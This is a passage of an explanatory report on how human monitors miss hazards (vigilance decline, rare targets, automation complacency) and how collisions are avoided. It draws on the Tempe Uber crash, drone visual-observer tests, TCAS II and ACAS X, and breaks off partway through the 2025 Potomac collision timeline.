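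In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal to help distinguish lost sensitivity from lapses of attention. People who have lost sensitivity mainly miss faint signals, while lapses cause people to miss obvious ones too. They found evidence for lost sensitivity, reluctance to report signals, and lapses. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large earlier data set, they found evidence that what had appeared to be lost sensitivity was due to lapses.

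Growing reluctance to report therefore has the most consistent support, and lapses in attention deserve more consideration than they used to receive. An observer watching a nearly empty sky has few events to judge, which makes a loss of sensitivity less likely under Parasuraman's scheme. An operator could counter reluctance, but not lapses in attention, by requiring the observer to call out anything that might be an aircraft, though this would produce more false alarms.

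### Why attention fails

Psychologists also disagree about what causes these changes. One account is that monitoring is hard work and gradually depletes a limited supply of attention. According to the underload account, the task is so monotonous that people stop engaging with it and respond mindlessly. A third account is that attention moves to something more interesting, such as plans for the evening, rather than running out.

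Harder tasks should help to distinguish the accounts, because they should steepen the decline if attention runs out but keep people engaged if the problem is underload. The analysis by See and colleagues supports depletion, since sensitivity fell more in more demanding tasks. So does a 40-minute simulated drive in which people monitored a partially automated car. They detected fewer hazards as time went on, did worse when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding, and reported high workload and stress. However, a harder task would lower detection on any account, so the strongest evidence for depletion is a steeper decline in harder tasks.

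The depletion account does not easily explain why interruptions help. A telephone call uses attention, yet it helped Mackworth's volunteers recover. Underload or mind-wandering fits this result better, because any change of activity might bring a person's attention back to the task. Researchers can also test for mind-wandering by using unmistakable targets, since mind-wandering should cause people to miss even these, and by stopping people at random to ask what they were thinking about.

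Part of the explanation may be that people learn how rare targets are. In 1978, Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that participants generally began by reporting more targets than there were. As they reduced their reports towards the true number, they also made fewer correct detections. On this account, people can become more reluctant to report targets without being tired or bored.

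More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person. The distinction matters for safeguard design because each explanation suggests a different remedy: rest for depleted attention, more activity for underload, and more frequent targets for people who have learned to expect none.

### Rare targets

Experiments that vary how often a target appears support Craig's emphasis on expectation. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows contained a target, depending on the group. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and made fewer false alarms, which is consistent with being more reluctant to report a target. This reluctance increased most over time when targets were rare, while average sensitivity did not change.

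*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes a task resembling baggage screening, in which people looked for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rarest, but people had become used to answering that there was nothing there.

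Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect does not depend on a long watch, so a fresh observer can miss a rare hazard in the first few minutes. It is another reason that detection was probably better in the ASSURE flights, where encounters were frequent, than it is in ordinary work. Even one target per hundred images is a high rate compared with how often a drone's observer sees an aircraft on a collision course.

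### Checking automation that usually works

Automation means people intervene even less often, because they have to act only when the machine fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that this makes people worse at checking the automation. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed.

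*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with the same basic design and 24 participants. The gauges showed 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The automation always caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) for some participants and 9 (about 56 per cent) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

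The difference between constant and changing automation was not statistically significant in the first block, but it was significant in every later block. People whose automation kept changing soon detected more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with constant automation continued to detect far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete failure. Participants who had used constant automation improved, but still did worse than the others.

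The rarity of malfunctions alone cannot explain the result. The two groups with constant systems performed about equally, although one had only two malfunctions to catch in each block and the other had seven. The experiment also does not support the common belief that people always check more reliable automation less. Within this range of reliability, performance depended on whether the automation behaved predictably.

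It may also be unfair to call some of this behaviour complacency. The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so checking the gauges less often was partly a sensible use of limited time. In the 1993 experiments, people caught failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task. But everyone in the main comparison had the same competing tasks, and those with changing automation still checked it more effectively. People therefore seem to have trusted constant automation more than they should have.

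*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people follow faulty automated advice or fail to act because the automation has not prompted them.

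### The work that automation leaves to people

Ten years before the flight-simulator experiments, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can increase the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to handle the tasks they could not automate.

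She argued that the operator must first notice that the automation has gone wrong, which means watching for long periods for something unlikely. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The operator must then take over, using skills that fade without regular use. The better the automation, the less practice the operator gets and the more unusual the situations in which they are needed.

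Bainbridge pointed out that adding an alarm to monitor the automation does not remove the need for a person to monitor, because someone must notice if the alarm fails. A later commentary, also called *Ironies of automation* (2020), applied her half-hour limit to people expected to take control of a self-driving car in an emergency.

Bainbridge overstated the limit. Mackworth's results show a moderate fall in detection, not that monitoring becomes impossible after 30 minutes. But Bainbridge's argument depends only on people being worse at watching for rare failures than at controlling a process themselves, and on designers assigning them the watching anyway. The experiments on rare targets and constant automation support the first claim, and cars with partial automation are a widespread example of the second.

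### Drivers of partially automated cars

Partial automation steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to intervene. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for a month and recorded them on video. By the end of the month, the ten who drove a Volvo with partial automation were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

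The sample was small, and a driver who looks away does not necessarily miss a hazard. Still, the study shows that attention declined over weeks as the drivers learned what the car could do. A night's sleep would not reverse this decline, and laboratory sessions of an hour or two are too short to show it.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has examined what happens when such drivers do miss hazards. Its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, closed in April 2024 after a review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most of the drivers whose crash data NHTSA analysed either did not brake or steer,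 or did so only at the last moment. (The investigation also led to a recall that changed how the cars check on their drivers.)

Five seconds is a long time for a driver to notice a hazard and react, so poor eyesight and slow reactions are unlikely to explain these crashes. The figures do not measure how often drivers using Autopilot fail to notice hazards, because they exclude every case in which a driver intervened successfully. Drivers without automation also get distracted, and the figures do not establish whether the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot.

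The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate, had already reached similar conclusions about individual crashes. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) cites two crashes involving partial automation, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both. The report is mainly about a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, where the person at the wheel was a trained employee whose job was to keep watch.

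### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with a safety driver behind the wheel. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the safety driver:

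| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 350 feet ahead, but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object"; expects her to stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
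| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises a bicycle directly in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
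| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians trying to cross outside a crosswalk, although safety drivers regularly encountered them.

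Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over. It did not alert the safety driver when the delay began. If the collision was unavoidable after the delay, the software did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the car travelled about 60 feet during the delay.

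The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably optimistic, but a separate track test with a dummy also ended in no collision or a much slower one.

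Because both automatic responses were unavailable, only the safety driver could have prevented the crash. Investigators found that she had a clear line of sight throughout. They concluded that an attentive driver might not have noticed the pedestrian until the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, but would then have had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. This estimate seems cautious because it subtracts the whole stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. At the measured braking performance, a driver 243 feet away would have had about 2.6 seconds to begin full braking.

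The safety driver spent 34 per cent of the time while the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity.

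The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to her failure to monitor the road, and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The crash is weaker evidence of a vigilance decrement. She began streaming at 9.16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not gradually declined during the drive. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and that long record of uneventful trips is a more likely reason she thought she could watch something else.

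Uber's decisions made such behaviour more likely to go unnoticed. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, so the remaining person also had to record events on the tablet. The company banned phones and had a camera facing the safety driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, the number cannot show how common violations were, but it shows that the problem was not limited to one employee.

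### Whether the laboratory exaggerates the problem

Vigilance experiments may exaggerate how much attention people lose in real jobs. Participants usually perform a dull, meaningless task in which missing a target has no serious consequences, while professionals have training, responsibility and often some freedom to vary the work. *The vigilance decrement* acknowledges that many experiments have become unrealistic, partly because researchers need frequent false alarms to calculate sensitivity.

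Breast screening provides the best field evidence for this objection. In England, two specialists examine each woman's X-rays, usually in batches. A randomised trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, published in 2016, covered almost 1.2 million women. In half the batches, the second specialist examined the cases in reverse order. If specialists got worse during a batch, pairs working in opposite orders should have found more cancers, because each specialist would see early the cases the other saw late. Both groups found cancer in practically the same proportion of women.

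The result is strong evidence against a large decline in that job. But the typical batch contained only about 35 women, and a specialist must decide about each one, whereas a safety driver may have nothing to decide for hours. Industrial studies are also less reassuring. In 1977, Swets reviewed about 30 applications of signal detection theory, about half of them from industry. Overall, he found that people consistently became more reluctant to report targets over time, and that losses of sensitivity were much less common.

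Breast screening shows that experts doing real work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American hospital, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The specialists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six specialists later examined the same 100 cases as a separate set, in which half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

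Laboratory studies may understate this part of the problem because vigilance experiments typically present about 30 targets an hour, many more than an observer or safety driver is likely to encounter. Field studies tend to undercount misses, since an aircraft that an observer fails to notice usually passes at a safe distance and leaves no record of the mistake. Hospitals, by contrast, can eventually discover many of the cancers their specialists overlooked.

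## From seeing a hazard to avoiding it

When a drone has a visual observer, the observer and the pilot share the steps that follow a sighting. A wrong judgment by the observer can do more harm than a slow reaction by the pilot.

### The 12.5-second estimate

The FAA divides its estimate for a pilot in a cockpit into six parts:

| Event | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 |
| Recognise an aircraft | 1.0 |
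| Become aware of the collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide to turn left or right | 4.0 |
| Muscular reaction | 0.4 |
| Aircraft's lag | 2.0 |
| Total before the aircraft begins to move | 12.5 |

Judging and deciding take 9 of the 12.5 seconds, so a quicker hand movement or a more responsive aircraft would save little time. The FAA notes that the eyes need one to two seconds to refocus from an instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away, a delay that the table does not list separately. The FAA's total ends when the aircraft begins to move, so getting clear takes longer than 12.5 seconds, although ASSURE describes that figure as including the complete manoeuvre.

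The FAA took these numbers from a Canadian accident report, which referred to data from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center. ASSURE objects that the FAA does not describe the geometry of the encounters behind the numbers, and warns that the total may be neither typical nor conservative. Geometry probably matters most for the five seconds spent recognising a collision course, because the main cue is the other aircraft's apparent growth in size, which is slower when that aircraft is far away or closing slowly. The estimate is best treated as a rough minimum for one alert pilot.

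### How long a drone crew takes

In *Detecting and Assessing Collision Potential of Aircraft and Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Vance, Wallace and colleagues (2017) listed nine events for a drone crew, in place of the FAA's six. The observer sees the aircraft, recognises it, judges that it may be on a collision course and alerts the drone's pilot. The pilot then looks for the aircraft, reassesses the situation, decides what to do and gives the command, and the drone takes a moment to respond. Vance and colleagues expected the full sequence to take longer than 12.5 seconds, but they did not time it.

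Project A46, ASSURE's test of visual observers, supplied some of the missing times. In the Kansas tests, a real aircraft flew past the observers, but the drone was simulated. It flew at 400 feet and 45 knots in an area about 1.25 miles north of the observers, who could not see it. After spotting the aircraft, an observer told the drone's pilot to climb, descend or stay at the same height. Neither knew the aircraft's path in advance.

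| Step | Average time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Observer calls for a manoeuvre | 2 seconds | The researchers' impression; they did not time it |
| Pilot begins the manoeuvre | 17 seconds | Flight data from 37 runs |
| Drone completes the manoeuvre | 22 seconds | Flight data; a climb or descent of 200 to 300 feet |

The 17 seconds includes more than reaction time. Across 144 manoeuvres, the delay between the sighting and the start of the manoeuvre ranged from 6 to 98 seconds, largely because pilots usually waited until the aircraft was within 1.5 miles of the drone. To reduce this effect, ASSURE used only the 37 runs in which the aircraft was already within 1.25 miles of the drone when the observer saw it. The average delay in these runs was about 19 seconds, and ASSURE subtracted 2 seconds for the observer's call. Individual delays still ranged from 7 to 37 seconds,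 and some pilots may have been waiting on purpose.

Together, the three steps take about 41 seconds. The faster of the two aircraft, a Cirrus SR20, averaged 111 knots and would cover about 1.46 miles in that time. Observers first saw it at an average distance of 1.46 miles, so an average sighting left no time to spare. The slower Cessna 172 flew at 94 knots, and observers saw it from 1.90 miles away on average. It would cover that distance in about 63 seconds, leaving 22 seconds to spare.

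This calculation assumes the observer and the drone are in the same place, but in the test they were 1.25 miles apart. If an SR20 approaches from behind the observer and is 1.46 miles away when the observer sees it, it still has 2.71 miles to fly to the drone, which takes about 76 seconds. If it comes from the far side of the drone, it has only 0.21 miles to fly. It would reach a stationary drone in about six seconds, which is less time than the quickest pilot in the 37 runs took to start moving the drone.

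On the other hand, a drone may be safe before it completes its manoeuvre. The drone climbed or descended at an average of 624 feet per minute. If it started at the same height as the aircraft, it would take about 10 seconds to open a vertical gap of 100 feet, which is enough to prevent a near mid-air collision, and about 24 seconds to open the 250 feet needed to stay well clear.

### What the manoeuvres achieved

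ASSURE compared each actual flight with a calculated one in which the drone kept to a constant speed and height. It excluded four runs in which the drone had strayed far from its planned route, which left 336. The risk ratios in the table follow from its counts:

| Runs | Bad outcome | Without a reaction | Actual | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Near mid-air collision | 54 | 22 | 0.41 |
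| All | Loss of well clear | 193 | 165 | 0.85 |
| Drone manoeuvred | Near mid-air collision | 32 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Drone manoeuvred | Loss of well clear | 103 | 75 | 0.73 |
| No manoeuvre | Near mid-air collision | 22 | 18 | 0.82 |
| No manoeuvre | Loss of well clear | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |

Near mid-air collisions fell by about three-fifths, but losses of well clear fell by only a seventh. The size of the manoeuvres partly explains the difference. A drone that starts at the aircraft's height and descends 200 feet avoids a near mid-air collision, but it is well clear only if it is also far enough away horizontally.

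The drone manoeuvred in 32 of the 54 encounters that were heading for a near mid-air collision, and it escaped in 28 of them. The larger problem was that observers saw no need for a manoeuvre in the other 22, and 18 of those ended in a near mid-air collision. The remaining four probably did not because the drone's actual flight differed slightly from the calculated one. Wrong judgments therefore preceded 18 of the 22 near mid-air collisions that still occurred. A quicker pilot could not have prevented those 18, because the observer had not asked for a manoeuvre. If the drone had manoeuvred in all 54 encounters and escaped as often as it did in the 32, about seven near mid-air collisions would have remained. That estimate assumes that the other encounters were no harder to escape.

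Observers also called for many manoeuvres when no near mid-air collision was coming. The drone moved in 32 of the 54 encounters that were heading for a collision or near miss (59 per cent) and in roughly 112 of the other 282 (40 per cent), which gives a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.5. But moving was reasonable in 71 of those 112 encounters, because they would have led to a loss of well clear. Observers did only slightly better when loss of well clear is the criterion, with the drone moving in 53 per cent of the encounters that would have led to one and about 29 per cent of those that would not.

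ASSURE also criticised the observers because only 30.9 per cent of runs gained more than 100 feet of vertical separation. This figure is a misleading measure of the manoeuvres, because observers chose no manoeuvre in 57 per cent of runs. If nearly all the gains came from runs with a manoeuvre, about seven in ten manoeuvres added more than 100 feet. The vertical gap shrank by that much in only 0.7 per cent of runs. Observers were thus much better at choosing between up and down than at deciding whether the drone needed to move.

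The overall ratio of 0.41 is an uncertain guide to ordinary operations. The observers had little or no experience of the role and received about 30 minutes of training, so practised observers might judge better. But they also expected an aircraft in every run, and observers on a long, uneventful watch would probably do worse. The ratio may also reflect the distance between the observers and the drone, which deprived them of information they needed.

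### Why observers misjudge a collision

To predict a collision, an observer needs to know where both aircraft are and how each is moving. The observer can see which direction an aircraft is in but has to estimate its distance. *A Review of Research Related to Unmanned Aircraft System Visual Observers* (Williams and Gildea, 2014) describes experiments on this problem that Crognale published in 2009. In one, 14 people watched a drone with a ten-foot wingspan circle at known positions. Their estimates were off by an average of about 40 per cent for distance and 60 per cent for altitude, and tended to be too high.

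Errors of this size can make an observer miss a collision course. Suppose an aircraft is flying east, directly towards a drone 1.25 miles north of the observer. If the observer overestimates the aircraft's distance by 40 per cent, its path appears to be 1.75 miles away, half a mile beyond the drone, so the observer sees no reason to call for a manoeuvre.

Crognale's last experiment tested collision judgments directly. Observers could not estimate the potential for a collision unless they saw both aircraft at the same time. Williams and Gildea report that the researchers had difficulty with the protocol, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. A46 supports the same conclusion with many more runs, although ASSURE did not include a comparison group that could see the drone.

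When both aircraft are in view, an observer can watch the gap between them without estimating how far away each one is. Dolgov (2016), in *Moving towards Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration into the National Airspace System*, suggested that observers follow the two paths as if they were on a flat surface and give a warning when the paths converge. This works as a quick check, but aircraft that appear to converge may be far apart in depth or height.

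Vance and colleagues found that people also make serious errors when they can see both aircraft. Ten people from a flight school watched a Cessna 172 approach a small drone and estimated how many seconds remained before the two met. The actual time averaged 54 seconds, and the error averaged 17. Participants overestimated the time left in 26 of 37 estimates, so observers would tend to act late. ASSURE's review describes this as overestimating the closure rate, which wrongly suggests that they would act early. A complete response takes 41 seconds, which would have left 13 seconds to spare in the average encounter, less than the average error.

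Height was even more deceptive. The participants knew that the Cessna always flew 200 feet above the drone, yet eight of the ten said that the drone sometimes appeared to be level with the Cessna or above it. They reported this illusion in 19 of 39 encounters, and one participant, an experienced commercial pilot, called it overpowering. People can mistake a large, distant object for a close one and a small object for a distant one.

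Such an illusion could make an observer tell the pilot to climb into the path of the aircraft. The FAA's summary of the A46 project, *Validate Visual Detection and Avoidance Operations Standards for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, gives this danger of manoeuvring towards a crewed aircraft as one reason for the research. The low rate of harmful vertical manoeuvres in A46 does not rule out the danger, because observers who could not see the drone could not experience the illusion.

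Standing beside the drone's pilot may improve an observer's judgment. In Dolgov's experiment in the New Mexico desert, an observer had to predict when a light aircraft and a small drone would pass within 100 metres of each other horizontally. He gave a timely warning in 14 of 18 such encounters when he stood beside the pilot, and in 15 of 23 when he was at a separate position with a radio. The researchers noted that the two men, when together, could point at the aircraft and the drone instead of describing their positions.

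The difference is too small to establish that standing beside the pilot helps, since Dolgov analysed only one observer's predictions because the other two could hear that observer's warnings. The published sensitivities, 1.83 beside the pilot and 1.36 apart, were also calculated from false-alarm rates half as high as the counts imply. Recalculated from the counts, they are about 1.33 and 0.82, which still favours standing together.

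Crognale also found that a high detection rate does not guarantee enough time to respond. In his first experiment, observers wore earplugs and searched for a drone flying straight at them from one of eight directions. They saw it in 224 of 240 trials, at an average distance of 327 metres, when it was about 13 seconds away. Only 118 of the sightings left at least 12 seconds, which Williams and Gildea took as the minimum for a pilot to respond. A crew with A46's average times would need 19 seconds to begin a manoeuvre.

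Crognale concluded that observers are unlikely to do much to prevent collisions when they don't know where an aircraft will appear and have no sound or radio call to help them. This conclusion is too pessimistic for the conditions in A46, where observers called for manoeuvres that prevented 28 of 54 near mid-air collisions. But those observers were looking for larger aircraft, could hear them, and could concentrate on one part of the sky.

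### Drivers who have to take over

A driver who takes over from automation usually has only seconds to respond, but does not have to wait for a message from an observer. The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash implies that the safety driver started steering about 1 second after she looked up and braking after 1.7 seconds, although the impact may have prompted the braking. One driver's response cannot show how quickly drivers generally react, but hers was quick compared with a drone crew's.

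She looked up about 2.9 seconds after an attentive driver might have noticed the pedestrian, a longer delay than her 1.7-second reaction time. The NTSB estimated that such a driver had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking, so her reaction would have been just quick enough if she had been watching the road.

A late takeover also limits how well the driver can manoeuvre. The Uber car travelled only about one foot between the safety driver's first steering movement and the impact, so steering could not have changed its path significantly. Even with slightly more time, a driver who has just looked up may not know whether the next lane is clear. Someone who has been watching the traffic can use that knowledge to choose between braking and steering.

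An alert can bring the driver's attention back to the road, but it has to come early enough for the driver to respond and brake. If full braking had to begin 2 seconds before impact, as the NTSB's estimate implies, a driver who took 1.7 seconds to respond would have needed an alert 3.7 seconds before impact. Uber's software had detected the pedestrian by then but had not predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have had to alert the safety driver while it was still uncertain about the pedestrian's path, and alerting that early would also have produced more false alarms.

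### The delay of a video link

A remote driver or pilot also loses time to the data link in both directions, and the gap to the hazard keeps closing throughout:

*distance lost = closing speed × (video delay + command delay)*

If each delay is half a second, the link adds one second in total. In that second, a drone flying at 45 knots towards an SR20 at 111 knots closes the gap by about 263 feet, a small loss for the crew when the whole response takes 41 seconds. A car at 39 mph covers only 57 feet in the same time, but the delay matters far more because, in the Tempe example, it would use up more than half of the 1.9 seconds available to an attentive driver. A person who takes 1.7 seconds to brake would respond in time from inside the car but too late over the link.

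The delay recurs with every correction. After giving a command, the operator waits a full second to see its effect. Until then, the machine may appear not to have responded, and an operator who repeats the command may turn it too far. If the link fails, the machine can avoid the hazard only with its own sensors and software.

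## Automated collision avoidance in the air

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) traces TCAS to a long series of accidents. Following these accidents, the board made 116 recommendations on mid-air collisions between 1967 and 1987. In January 1989, after the Cerritos collision killed 82 people, the FAA published a rule requiring TCAS on large airliners.

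The version on those aircraft, TCAS II, does most of the judging and deciding for the crew, but the pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. Judging and deciding take 9 of the 12.5 seconds in the FAA's estimate of a pilot's response.

### How TCAS II works

TCAS II depends on transponders, which are radios that reply automatically to a query from a radar or another aircraft. It works in six steps:

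1. It repeatedly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft.
2. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and gets a rough direction from its antenna. The reply also gives the altitude, if the transponder can report it.
3. It compares successive replies to find how fast the distance is shrinking and whether the other aircraft is climbing or descending. From this it estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest.
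4. If that time falls below a threshold, it issues a traffic advisory. A voice says "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol changes shape and colour on the display.
5. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". Red and green arcs on the vertical speed scale show the pilots which rates to avoid and which to fly.
6. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that the manoeuvres increase the gap.

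Pilots learn to follow a resolution advisory immediately but not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone, as Wagner explained in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board. Coordination fails if one crew does the opposite of its resolution advisory, as happened in the Überlingen collision of 2002.

The basic estimate in step 3 is distance divided by closing speed. Two aircraft 1 nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots have about 18 seconds. The formula is less useful when aircraft converge slowly. At 0.3 nautical miles and a closing speed of 20 knots, it gives 54 seconds, although a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore also uses a minimum distance. During a descent below 900 feet, it issues a traffic advisory 20 seconds before closest approach or at 0.3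 nautical miles, whichever comes first.

TCAS II measures direction too coarsely to work out where the other aircraft is heading, so it never tells pilots to turn. Its usefulness also depends on what the other aircraft carries:

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What TCAS II can provide |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | Traffic advisory |
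| Transponder that reports altitude | Traffic and resolution advisories |
| TCAS II | Traffic advisory and coordinated resolution advisories |

Unnecessary alerts are a persistent problem. If an aircraft climbs quickly and levels off 1,000 feet below another, TCAS II may order a manoeuvre because it projects the climb forward and has no data on the pilot's intention to level off. It also often issues instructions when pilots are deliberately passing close to an aircraft they can see.

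To avoid such alerts near the ground, the designers made TCAS II stop giving resolution advisories, its instructions to pilots, below 900 feet above the ground in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. Without these limits, aircraft waiting beside a runway would have triggered instructions to aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would allow lower limits, but the limits never changed, according to the NTSB.

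### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II, is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for airliners, Xu for drones and Xr for helicopters. TCAS II applies fixed rules to the current paths of the two aircraft, while ACAS X compares the likely consequences of waiting and of each instruction it could give.

The developers do most of this calculation before the system flies. They describe a huge number of situations by quantities such as the difference in height, the climb rates and the time left. A probability model represents what the aircraft might do next, including unexpected climbs and descents. The developers assign a large penalty to a near collision and smaller ones to disturbing the crew or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer then uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the closest approach, to find the expected penalty for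 every choice in every situation. The aircraft carries the results as a table.

In simplified form, ignoring the cost of any later instruction, the calculation is

*expected cost = chance of a near collision × its cost + cost of the instruction*

The following invented example assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a near collision and 10 to an instruction. The other aircraft is at a slightly higher altitude.

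| Time left | Choice | Chance of a near collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Wait | 0.5% | 5 |
| 40 seconds | Descend | 0.1% | 11 |
| 20 seconds | Wait | 6% | 60 |
| 20 seconds | Climb | 4% | 50 |
| 20 seconds | Descend | 0.5% | 15 |

At 40 seconds, waiting has the lowest penalty because the problem may disappear and there is still time to act if it does not. At 20 seconds, descending is the best choice. In flight, the system's measurements of the other aircraft's position are never exact, so it averages the penalties for each action over all the positions and speeds that fit those measurements.

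The developers set the costs by judgment. If they raised the cost of an instruction from 10 to 60, waiting would have the lowest cost even at 20 seconds. The crew would get fewer unnecessary instructions but would have less time to respond when they needed one.

ACAS X also has better information than TCAS II. It receives ADS-B broadcasts, which include the other aircraft's direction and speed, and checks them against transponder replies. If a broadcast looks wrong, ACAS X can rely on the replies alone.

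The NTSB cites FAA simulations in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent compared with TCAS II. A gain in both must come from better predictions or better data, not from a different threshold. The 20 per cent compares ACAS Xa with TCAS II, so it is not a risk ratio as used so far, which compares having a system with having none. If TCAS II had a risk ratio of 0.20, for example, a 20 per cent improvement would give ACAS Xa a ratio of 0.16.

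These results come from simulations. As of the NTSB's report in January 2026, no airline was using ACAS Xa. Its technical standard dates from 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for Europe. American rules still do not require airlines to replace TCAS II.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and the three in the helicopter died. The weather was clear enough for visual flight, and the airliner had a working TCAS II.

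The helicopter was following a published river route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. No procedure separated helicopters on the route from aircraft landing on that runway. One controller was handling both kinds of traffic on separate frequencies, so the two crews could hear the controller but not each other.

The controller relied on visual separation, under which a pilot who reports another aircraft in sight becomes responsible for keeping clear of it. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from radar data and the recorders on both aircraft:

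| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 260 | The controller clears the airliner, which was heading for runway 1, to circle and land on runway 33 |
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the airliner, but the word "circling" does not reach them. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and requests visual separation, which the controller approves |
| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the control tower |
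| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter crew can see the airliner. At about the same time, the airliner's TCAS II announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but one of its pilots has briefly pressed the transmit switch, which blocks the words "pass behind" |
| 15 | The instructor pilot again reports the aircraft in sight and requests visual separation, and the controller approves |
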